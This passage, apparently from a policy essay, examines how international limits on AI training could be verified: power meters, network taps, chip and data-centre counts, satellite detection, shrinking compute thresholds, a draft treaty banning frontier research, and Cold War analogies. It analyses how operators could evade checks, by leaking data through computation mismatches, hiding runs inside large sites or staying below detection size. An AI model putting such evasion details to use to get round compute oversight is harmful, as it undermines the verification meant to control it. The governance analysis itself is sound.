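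Electricity meters are simpler still, but they are weak evidence by themselves. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used measurements from Nvidia's A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work could be consistent with a perfect meter's readings. In the worst case it was 116 per cent of what the chip could do at full speed in its declared mode, because the energy used per operation varies so much. The figure fell to about 6 per cent on the assumption that inspectors could also repeat the declared work under matching conditions and faced the most restricted operator. Meters are therefore useful mainly as an addition to re-running the work.

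Baker and colleagues propose six layers of monitoring that combine such devices with information from people: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each complete layer is meant to be able to verify compliance without the others. If each had a 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation and they failed independently, at least one would expose it about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6⁶).

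The layers are probably less independent than that. Taps and sensors both depend on trusted clusters and on re-running declared work, so a flaw in the clusters or the re-running would weaken both layers. The human layers don't depend on either, and governments could set them up quickly. It is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

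### What nobody has tested yet

Estimates of how soon these systems could work refer to different tasks. Scher and Thiergart write that inspections could start at once, by which they mean counting chips and installing cameras. But an inspector standing next to a computer "can learn essentially nothing" about its calculations without special tools, according to an explainer from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often replace missing technology. That is true for locating and disconnecting chips, but much less so for working out what they compute.

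Cankaya's "weeks or months" is a requirement for the finished system, not a prediction of when it will be ready. The tap itself should be cheap to develop. The *Fingerprinting* paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost roughly as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, and a single AI server would be enough for a small trial. But the software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000. The tap's designers point to similar equipment that already runs at full speed, but say the whole arrangement still needs practical tests.

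The biggest known weakness of these systems is that repeating AI work has not always given exactly the same results, so inspectors must tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide information in them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a large model in under three days. Cankaya's promising answer is to have the operator record the type of chip, the software versions and a few other details so that the audit computers can repeat the arithmetic exactly. A prototype has done this for a small language model with four billion parameters, but nobody has yet made the method efficient.

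An operator could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for proving that a computation took place as described without revealing its contents. This would make the audit room unnecessary, but it is very slow. In one system that Cankaya cites, a single A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over about 2,000 word fragments. That might be fast enough for occasional spot checks.

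A working system would also need a procedure for handling false alarms, since a mismatch might come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray. The parties could not excuse every mismatch as a malfunction, because cheats would have little to fear, or treat every malfunction as cheating, because the agreement would soon collapse. Cankaya wants engineers to study typical errors in advance and the parties to agree on how to investigate a mismatch, but does not specify the procedure.

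Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers might build and install devices outside the chip after as little as several months of focused work. But they rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today, and verifiable only after five years of serious effort. Their system also needs secure buildings, inspections of all the relevant hardware and a neutral data centre where both sides can run secret tests. Baker and colleagues give no date. They expect that a determined state could get around the chip features and external devices until substantial research has been done.

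The five-year estimate seems to me the most useful of these, mostly because it rests on pessimistic assumptions.

Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss, that algorithms will improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use the monitored chips for secret work. Their system would still need governments to want it and pay for it.

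### Assurance against secrecy

The Oxford plan aims to prove compliance without exposing secrets. It could use "confidential computing", which some recent AI chips, including the H100, already offer. The hardware keeps data hidden even while the chip works on it and can certify which program ran. The plan could instead use network devices that produce hashes. Either way, the operator later reveals the data only inside the neutral data centre, where the inspectors' tests run automatically and only the results come out. Harack and colleagues concede that no real system would achieve this aim perfectly.

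In *Proving the Negative*, an article in the national-security magazine *War on the Rocks*, Daley (2026) is much less confident that better technology will make agreement easier. He argues that solving one verification problem for AI can make another worse. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors may want to know how many chips a country has, how it connects them and how busy they are. This information also shows how fast the country could mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work.

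An inspected country that fears such exposure restricts access, which raises more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in other countries can use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which expose more. AI speeds up this cycle because a system that is better at spotting a forbidden run in the data is also better at extracting other information. A country also has to consider what a rival might learn from stored data with the tools available in ten years.

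Daley's main historical example is the nuclear test ban. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each on-site inspection was also an opportunity to spy. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not seismological findings, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests altogether. AI negotiators likewise have no formula for deciding whether a 95 per cent chance of detection is enough.

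Harack and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the Cold War. They say new ways of verifying missiles gave governments more options and eventually made possible the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Neither precedent settles the matter for AI. The two positions are also less opposed than they look, because the Oxford forecast depends on political will and Daley's argument is about how that will might fade.

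The technical designs give him some support. Cankaya's audit room exposes the operator's models and customer data to the inspectors' computers, and a leak of even a few bits could matter. A room in every data centre would mean many places to guard, while a single shared room would require operators to send sensitive data off site. The rule that nothing leaves until the computers agree protects the operator's secrets, but a deliberate fault can still transmit a small amount of information, so the parties would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

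On the other hand, these designs already provide some of what Daley calls "filterability", meaning that the inspected side can check exactly what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. An operator who sees a copy of every outgoing hash and verdict has far more control than one who must trust a visiting inspector not to look at anything secret. But an intelligence agency might still work out the timing of a laboratory's experiments by combining a long series of harmless-looking reports with satellite pictures and hiring records, and no device in a data centre can prevent that.

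Daley proposes that rival countries test candidate systems together before their negotiating positions harden, measuring both what the systems detect and what they leak. Scientists did this for nuclear tests, in an international group whose methods later became part of the 1996 test-ban treaty's monitoring system. That work took two decades. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially.

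## How many chips and sites there are to watch

Inspectors who sample chips need to know how many chips there are. Manufacturers do not consistently publish their sales, so the best public figures are Epoch AI's estimates, which are based on company accounts, analysts' research and press reports. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), 660,000 H100-equivalents made up roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns around 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies 20 million. Both totals rest on the same sales estimates, so their agreement is little evidence that they are accurate, but they are a reasonable starting point for a monitoring body.

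Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts its growth over a more recent year at 2.6 times. At that rate the world would have more than 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. According to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You, 2026), the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. Even so, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips have the computing power of 2 million H100s, or about 9 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025.

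Inspectors would count chips rather than computing power, and each new TPU has as much computing power as two or three H100s. The total computing power of Broadcom's shipments doubled from the second quarter to the third, while the number of chips rose by only about 65 per cent. So the number of chips to track grows more slowly than the computing power, but each missing chip matters more.

### What the totals leave out

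For most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound of the 90 per cent confidence interval is about twice the lower bound. For Google's TPUs at the end of 2025, the interval runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. This precision is good enough for comparing companies or countries, but the 1.4 million gap is far larger than any cluster an inspector might be looking for.

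The totals cover five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), whose chips provide the large majority of the world's AI compute. They include chips that owners have since scrapped, but not stock that the makers have yet to sell. A chip enters the totals when its maker delivers it, often to a company that assembles servers, and it may take weeks or months more before the chip is running in a data centre.

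An H100-equivalent is a rough unit because Epoch AI calculates it from the number of simple 8-bit operations a chip can do in theory. Memory and the links between chips also matter. Li took these into account and found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in the same year that ordinary computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. A body concerned about mass deployment of AI agents would have badly underestimated the growth if it had tracked only the number of H100-equivalents.

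### A few large owners and many small ones

Five American companies own most of the stock. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Chinese companies together held just over 5 per cent, less than any of the biggest American owners, although this excludes smuggled chips and whatever computing power the companies rent abroad. Applied to a total of 22 million, Epoch AI's estimates give approximately this division:

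| Owner | Share of world stock | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 25% | 5 million |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 46% | 10 million |
| All Chinese companies, lawful purchases only | 5% | 1.1 million |
| xAI | 3% | 0.7 million |
| Everyone else | about 21% | 4.6 million |

Epoch AI has no complete breakdown of the last row, but expects the most important group in it to be the "neoclouds", newer and smaller cloud companies that concentrate on AI. The largest, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of data centres in operation, which probably makes it a bigger owner than xAI. Nebius, Nscale and Lambda are also large, and there are at least dozens more. Businesses that prefer to keep their data on their own machines also buy AI chips, as do research organisations such as the US national laboratories. Projects backed by governments outside the United States for national reasons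 made up around 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though companies seem to own most of these projects.

Because ownership is so concentrated, a monitoring body could learn who owns more than two thirds of the world's AI compute by questioning five companies, all subject to American law. But four of the five rent out computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. To find out who is training what, the monitoring body would also need the cloud companies' customer records.

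Monitoring the remaining fifth would take far more work per chip. Its owners are spread across many countries and hold anywhere from a few hundred chips to hundreds of thousands, and Epoch AI's ownership data does not record where any of the chips are. Smuggled chips are probably included in these figures under another owner's name, since the sales data counts chips when they leave the manufacturer.

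### How much hardware a training run needs

Whether an authority can afford to overlook the small owners depends on how many chips a forbidden training run would take. Suppose that an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or about 40 per cent of its maximum. (Sastry and colleagues assumed 30 per cent, which would raise the numbers below by a third.) A day has 86,400 seconds, so each chip does

4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day.

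A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, half the compute used for GPT-4, takes about 290,000 chip-days, or 2,900 chips running for 100 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 290 chips for the same time.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s need 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt each. Real sites seem to need somewhat more. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI, or 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. When the world's stock stood at just over 15 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* calculated that the chips alone would draw more than 10 gigawatts, and that servers, cooling and other equipment would roughly double the total. That works out at about 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

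| Size of run | H100s needed for 100 days | Power | Share of New Carlisle's compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.3–0.5 MW | 0.04% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 3–5 MW | 0.4% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 29–45 MW | 4% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 145,000 | 145–230 MW | 21% |

The last row is roughly the size of the training run that produced xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, which Epoch AI listed as the largest known at the time.

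A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only about 2,900 chips, or one in every 7,600 of the 22 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, but it is still too expensive for a hobbyist. New Carlisle's cost of $35 billion works out to about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including the buildings. At that rate, 2,900 chips would cost around $145 million, and 290 chips around $15 million. A great many companies could afford the smaller sum, and renting the chips for 100 days would cost much less than buying them.

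The table also shows that somebody could hide such a run inside a known data centre. New Carlisle could do 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days with 0.4 per cent of its chips, or in about ten hours with all of them at the same efficiency.

### How many data centres there are

No complete list of AI data centres is public. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. The database's first version, described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, covered 13 large American sites with about 15 per cent. An earlier catalogue, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), listed more than 500 systems but covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total performance as of March 2025. The 86 sites cover a much larger share than those 500 systems did because most new compute goes into very large buildings.

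The other 56 per cent of the 22 million H100-equivalents would fill about 1,200 sites if each held 10,000, or 12,000 sites if each held 1,000, and the total stock has grown since. Most of these sites are presumably ordinary facilities that researchers have not yet mapped, but an inspectorate would still have to visit them or find another way to clear them.

Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months. In August 2024 the largest was a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, with 80,000 H100-equivalents. By June 2025 New Carlisle had reached 300,000. The largest in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre with 81,000 H100-equivalents has 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity, which implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2.

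### What gives a site away

Satellites are the best tool for finding large sites. Epoch AI first looks for candidates in the news, satellite images and its own earlier research. It then uses more images, building permits and company statements to work out each site's size. Cooling is the most useful clue, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat sits outdoors. Researchers estimate a site's power from the number and type of its cooling units, then estimate its compute from that power and the likely type of chip.

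Satellite monitoring also works in China, at least for a very large site. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 170 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI judged from an August 2026 image that one building was in operation, because its structure was complete and some of its cooling fans showed coloured smears. Such smears appear when something moves while the satellite takes the picture, so the fans were turning.

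Satellite images of a data centre's roof do not identify the chips inside. The estimate for Horinger also relies on company disclosures and on what is known about Huawei's chip supply, and a government with something to hide would try to keep such information from being published. In Federal Reserve (2026) charts of AI computing capacity, the Chinese figures are treated as lower bounds because coverage is limited, and the chart of planned clusters omits China. The method is also not fully open. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its methodology but not the details of how to read the images, while the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its data-centre model to businesses. Baker and colleagues rank satellite images among the less robust methods, useful as a supplement to their six layers.

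Nobody has measured precisely how small a site must be to escape notice. The closest available figure is 10,000 H100-equivalents, the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten judged unhidden sites mostly detectable. By the arithmetic above, such a site draws 10 to 16 megawatts and can do 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A site that does 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time would be less than a third of that size, so an authority could easily miss it even if the owner did nothing to hide it.

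The largest secret site that the two could not rule out would have 100,000 H100-equivalents. It could repeat Grok 4's training run in less than five months, but it would need at least 100 megawatts of power.

Power records have similar strengths and weaknesses to satellites. A new 100-megawatt connection requires the grid operator's cooperation, and few kinds of building need one. A load of 3 to 5 megawatts could belong to a factory or an ordinary data centre, and half a megawatt to almost any sizeable business. An official who already suspects a particular building could learn something from its electricity bill, but searching a whole country's bills for signs of 290 chips would produce too many false alarms to investigate.

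Supplier records cover chips sold to sites of any size, so they are a natural way to look for small sites. A manufacturer knows how many chips it has sold and to whom. Epoch AI can only estimate this from outside, with most confidence for Nvidia and least for Amazon's Trainium chips, but a government could require manufacturers to hand over their sales ledgers. These ledgers show only the first buyer. If that buyer is a server assembler or a dealer, the government also needs the records of that company and any later resellers.

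Customs records can show which countries the chips go to. Epoch AI combined them with domestic production figures and estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. That is about twice China's 5 per cent share in the ownership data. The two figures cover different periods and measure different things, but part of the gap may come from smuggled chips, which the ownership figure leaves out.

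Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can also reveal discrepancies. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. The gap gives investigators a good lead, but it doesn't identify any chip, buyer or building.

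International trade statistics are coarser than this example suggests. According to World Trade Atlas, the broad product codes it uses group AI chips with all other chips, computers and parts, and do not show a shipment's route. At $50,000 per H100-equivalent, the hardware for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would be worth less than a twentieth of the Malaysian discrepancy. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) had to combine trade data with Chinese government records and company registers to get from national totals to actual buyers.

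All these methods look for chips concentrated in one place. Baker and colleagues point out that verifiers must also rule out large, decentralised collections of chips, because developers can spread a training run over many sites.

### Why a fixed threshold catches less each year

The examples so far treat 10²⁵ FLOP as if it always bought the same thing. It doesn't, because developers keep finding ways to train a model of given ability with less computation. If the compute needed for an ability is *C* today and halves every *h* months, then after *t* months it is

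*C* × 2^(−*t*/*h*).

Suppose an ability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today. The table shows how many H100s a developer would need to reach it in a 100-day run, under two assumptions about the speed of progress. The halving times are illustrative, not measured.

| Time from now | If the need halves every 12 months | If the need halves every 8 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| 1 year | 1,400 | 1,000 |
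| 2 years | 720 | 360 |
| 3 years | 360 | 130 |

A law that applies above 10²⁵ FLOP would cover this ability today, but a year later a developer could reach it with half the compute or less and fall outside the law. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the threshold would still cover the most powerful new models, and a growing number of them, which would add to the authority's workload.

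Better chips also make computing harder to detect from its power use. The record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months, while the record for power doubles every ten. If both trends hold, the compute per megawatt at the largest sites doubles roughly every two years, so the same number of FLOP draws less power from the grid and needs less cooling.

The price of using AI has fallen much faster than training needs, and the two declines are easy to confuse. Epoch AI finds that the cost of inference, or running a language model, at a fixed level of performance has dropped by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. This cost can fall because chips get cheaper, cloud companies accept lower profits, or a developer spends more on training to produce a smaller model that is cheap to run. In that last case, the training run gets larger while the price to users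 falls. A 900-fold price drop therefore does not mean that anyone can train the model with a nine-hundredth of the chips, and it is little help in deciding where to set a training threshold.

Even the slower of the two illustrative rates is a serious problem for detection. A run the size of Grok 4's takes 145,000 H100s for 100 days, which is very hard to hide. If the compute needed for the same ability halved every year, 10,000 H100s could do it in the same time after a little under four years. If it halved every eight months, that would take about two and a half years. A developer could then train at a site near the lower limit of what Koopmanschap and Barten consider detectable. An authority could respond by lowering its threshold each year, but each reduction would bring in more small owners, for whom public data is weakest. Lowering it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP would mean looking for clusters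 of 290 chips instead of 2,900, and the 4.6 million H100-equivalents outside the largest companies and China would be enough for almost 16,000 clusters of 290.

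## Watching researchers and their work

Lowering the compute threshold every year responds to new discoveries but does not prevent them, so some researchers want governments to restrict and monitor research as well as chips. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed plan, a full draft treaty. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents could stay outside monitored sites. A cluster of that size would take about a week to reach the lower limit and about two years to reach the upper one.

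These limits depend on algorithms staying roughly as they are. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability has fallen threefold a year. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years, and 16 chips would then do in a week what takes them two years today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at that rate.

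### What the draft agreement bans

The draft, from November 2025, would have the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Its article on research would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, improvements in AI chip manufacturing, and faster or more efficient chip designs. Many of these restrictions protect the monitoring system, since scattered sites and efficient chips are harder to detect. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

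A new international office would sort restricted work into "controlled" research, which governments monitor, and "banned" research, which nobody may fund, host, supervise, teach or publish. Sorting would be difficult because a cheaper way to train a model for drug discovery may also work for training a chatbot.

To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or who work in neighbouring fields, and would track their employment. Auditors would work inside high-risk organizations, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of banned research. This check could catch a secret group that makes a discovery on a few chips, because the group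 may need a large cluster to exploit it, and most large clusters would be under inspection.

To find undeclared projects, the draft relies on informants and national technical means, the satellites and other intelligence that states use to watch each other without consent. A country could also request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, but only if the treaty's Executive Council first agreed by consensus. The Council's founding members are the United States and China, so as drafted, either could apparently veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, though no country has ever requested one.

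MIRI's researchers acknowledge that this problem is unsolved. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), published three months before the draft, calls checking the research ban one of the plan's weak points and describes the proposed methods as a "kitchen sink approach". *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods, including sting operations, automated review of companies' code and lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the best ways of finding secret projects, but is uncertain how easily countries could verify a ban.

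The legal position in the United States is also unclear. Since 1946, American law has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The government tried to enforce this rule in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violates freedom of speech. A ban on publishing AI algorithms would raise the same question.

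### How many people would carry on

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superintelligence would kill everyone, accept that nobody can stop a scientist from thinking about algorithms at home. But in *Why a research ban?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that most people avoid seriously upsetting the world's police and intelligence agencies. They think a ban on publishing clever new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people and nearly all corporations, and that the police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest, who would also lose most of their funding.

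The 99.9 per cent figure is a guess. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. He too calls his estimate speculative. If effort is proportional to the number of people, his estimate leaves ten to a hundred times as much activity as the 99.9 per cent figure does.

How to interpret either guess depends on who counts as able to do the research. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors in the published credits of six leading models, and estimated that the top AI companies had around 5,000 technical staff. The head of Amazon's AGI laboratory said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. At the other extreme, millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The table applies three rates of defiance to these groups.

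| Group | Approximate size | If 0.1% carry on | If 1% carry on | If 10% carry on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People trusted with a frontier budget | 150 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 | 15 |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | 70 | 700 | 7,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge | 10 million | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |

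Police could probably keep track of five or even fifty people. They could not closely watch 10,000, though most people in the bottom row would never discover anything important. The argument for illegality is therefore fairly strong as long as progress depends on rare skills, but weakens quickly if moderately skilled people can contribute.

Legal deterrence is much weaker against governments. A law deters people from defying the state, but a scientist on a secret state project is obeying the state, which provides a salary, a laboratory and protection from the police, so the 99.9 per cent figure does not apply to such a project.

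### What one discovery would do

One successful research group would not necessarily build a superintelligence. If it found an improvement as large as the transformer, the training run that takes 16 chips two years would take them a little over three months. If the group published the method, no authority could recall it, and every threshold in the treaty would be about seven times too high. If it kept the method secret, it would still need chips to use it, and inspectors might notice an unapproved technique on any large cluster they monitored.

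Early experiments are very hard to detect. Scher cites a study that found developers had worked out about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less than eight H100-equivalents of computing capacity. The draft treaty would leave twice that capacity unmonitored. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and some of the most valuable improvements show their full benefit only at scale, so a hidden group could come up with many ideas but would struggle to tell which ones matter.

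A ban that slows progress can be worthwhile even if some people evade it. At today's rate, the hundredfold fall in compute needs takes about four years. If research effort dropped to a tenth and progress slowed in proportion, it would take 42 years. Progress might well slow less, because the remaining researchers could pick the most promising ideas first. If it slowed only with the square root of effort, the fall would take about 13 years. These figures are illustrations, but the difference between 13 and 42 years matters more than whether 99 or 99.9 per cent of people obey the ban.

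Yudkowsky and Soares also present the ban as a way to gain time. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they answer no, because researchers would probably find much more efficient methods eventually, or some rogue group would get around the ban. They hope the ban would last several decades, during which biotechnology might produce people clever enough to make superintelligence safe. A reader who finds that hope far-fetched could still value the delay, but would need another plan for using it.

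### When AI systems do the research

All these counts include only people, but AI agents already do part of the research at leading companies. Scher expects them to do a substantial share, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. Tracking a few thousand experts would then miss much of the work. Anyone with a capable enough model and enough unmonitored chips could run many copies of the model to do research, and smaller models can run on consumer hardware.

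Governments could respond by having software screen AI models' prompts and answers, or by allowing chips to run only approved models. Intrusive monitoring raises fewer legal and moral objections when it targets machines rather than people. But users can disguise forbidden work, and because running a model takes few chips, the authority would need to monitor nearly all chips to have much confidence that it was detecting such work.

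Automation also removes potential informants. A secret project that once needed 200 researchers might need a handful of people to look after the machines.

### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

If anyone could build dangerous AI at home, tracking experts and data centres would not be enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) considered this kind of situation in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, though his main examples are not about AI. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a "black ball" is a technology that destroys civilization by default. In his "easy nukes" scenario, people can make a nuclear weapon from materials like glass, metal and batteries.

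Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Because threats don't deter these people and the materials are everywhere, the state would have to catch them while they were still preparing. He calls this preventive policing. In the extreme version he describes, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI software analyses the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police.

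He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global GDP. That is around $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. The $140 is a threshold for affordability, not an estimate of the actual cost. He adds that the system might save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

The paper claims that if such a technology appears, only very effective policing could contain it, and that building the policing system afterwards might take too long. It gives no verdict on whether the system's benefits outweigh its dangers. Critics often read the paper as a recommendation, but Bostrom told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that it "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He lists serious drawbacks himself, including that the system could protect despots from rebellion and make people afraid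 to say anything unusual.

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance. If he is right about the trend, the case for such monitoring is much weaker.

Surveillance of AI researchers also faces practical problems. Software analysing camera footage could probably detect somebody assembling a bomb. Bostrom points out that a camera could also record everything a programmer types, but identifying forbidden research in that code would be as hard for the software as for the treaty's inspectors. The government running the cameras could also exempt its own laboratories. Bostrom acknowledges this limit, since he mentions AI as a technology that might tempt states to strike first and thinks domestic surveillance does little about that kind of danger without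 strong global governance. Scher and colleagues want to ban research partly so that nobody ever has to monitor home computers, which they consider morally undesirable even if it were possible.

### The silence of the physics journals

Physicists once tried to keep a dangerous line of research quiet, and a reader on the other side noticed. News of nuclear fission spread in January 1939, and within a year scientists had published nearly a hundred papers on it. Leo Szilard urged colleagues not to publish new results, but a rival team in Paris kept publishing. By May 1940 opinion in America was shifting. Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper on getting atomic energy from the common form of uranium, asked whether he should withhold it, and then did so.

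Anyone who read the journals could soon notice the silence. TIME reported that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship", and that *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new research was left to print. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover a new form of fission in 1940, was serving in the Red Army in 1942 when he came across recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he saw that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared and concluded that the West was working on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet project. The army released him in 1943, after intelligence reports had confirmed the Western work.

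Soviet spies in Britain had reported on the Western effort in 1941, so Flerov did not start the Soviet bomb programme alone. The secrecy protected a good deal of detail. Papers on the discovery of plutonium, written in 1941, were not published until 1946, when, as APS News (2024) recounts, the editor of *Physical Review* had only vague guidance from officials in deciding whether to publish them. The secrecy did not hide the project, however, and Flerov attended the first Soviet nuclear test on 29 August 1949, according to the Nuclear Museum.

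A monitoring body could also look for a sudden drop in publications, but it would need to know the normal rate. Flerov noticed the gap because papers had suddenly stopped appearing in a busy field. Under a research ban, every AI laboratory would stop publishing such work, so the absence of papers would not be evidence of secret research. Tracking individual careers might be more useful. If thirty specialists in the same subject left their jobs within a few months and nobody could say where they went, an intelligence agency would want to know why. The chance of noticing such a pattern is the best argument for the treaty's employment tracking.

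### Thousands of insiders at Biopreparat

The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme shows how much a determined state can hide. The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other civilian products. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, said it employed about 30,000 people at its peak in the 1980s.

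Western governments had suspicions but no proof. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this believable for years. The decisive evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He reportedly described a programme ten times larger than Western intelligence had thought. When American and British inspectors visited several sites in January 1991, their hosts still denied everything. In 1992 Alibek left for the United States and supplied much more detail, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

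So the programme went unexposed for about fifteen years despite its size. The buildings were large enough to see, but they had a plausible civilian purpose, as many data centres would. Most employees knew only their own part of the work, could not travel freely and had every reason to fear punishment. When the secret came out, the most important evidence came from a man who ran part of the programme.

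A crude calculation shows why this is worrying for AI. Biopreparat's thirty thousand people did at most 450,000 person-years of work over fifteen years, and the programme produced one decisive defector before 1990. A secret AI project with 200 people would total 600 person-years over three years. At the same rate, the chance that somebody exposes it is about 0.1 per cent. If only one Biopreparat employee in a hundred knew enough to expose the programme, while everyone on the AI project did, the chance rises to about 12 per cent.

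One defector is far too few to establish a rate, and the Soviet Union was an unusually closed country. AI researchers might also have a stronger motive to talk if they believed the project could kill them and their families, as Scher and colleagues hope. Still, both figures are too low to reassure a rival government.

### Protecting people who talk

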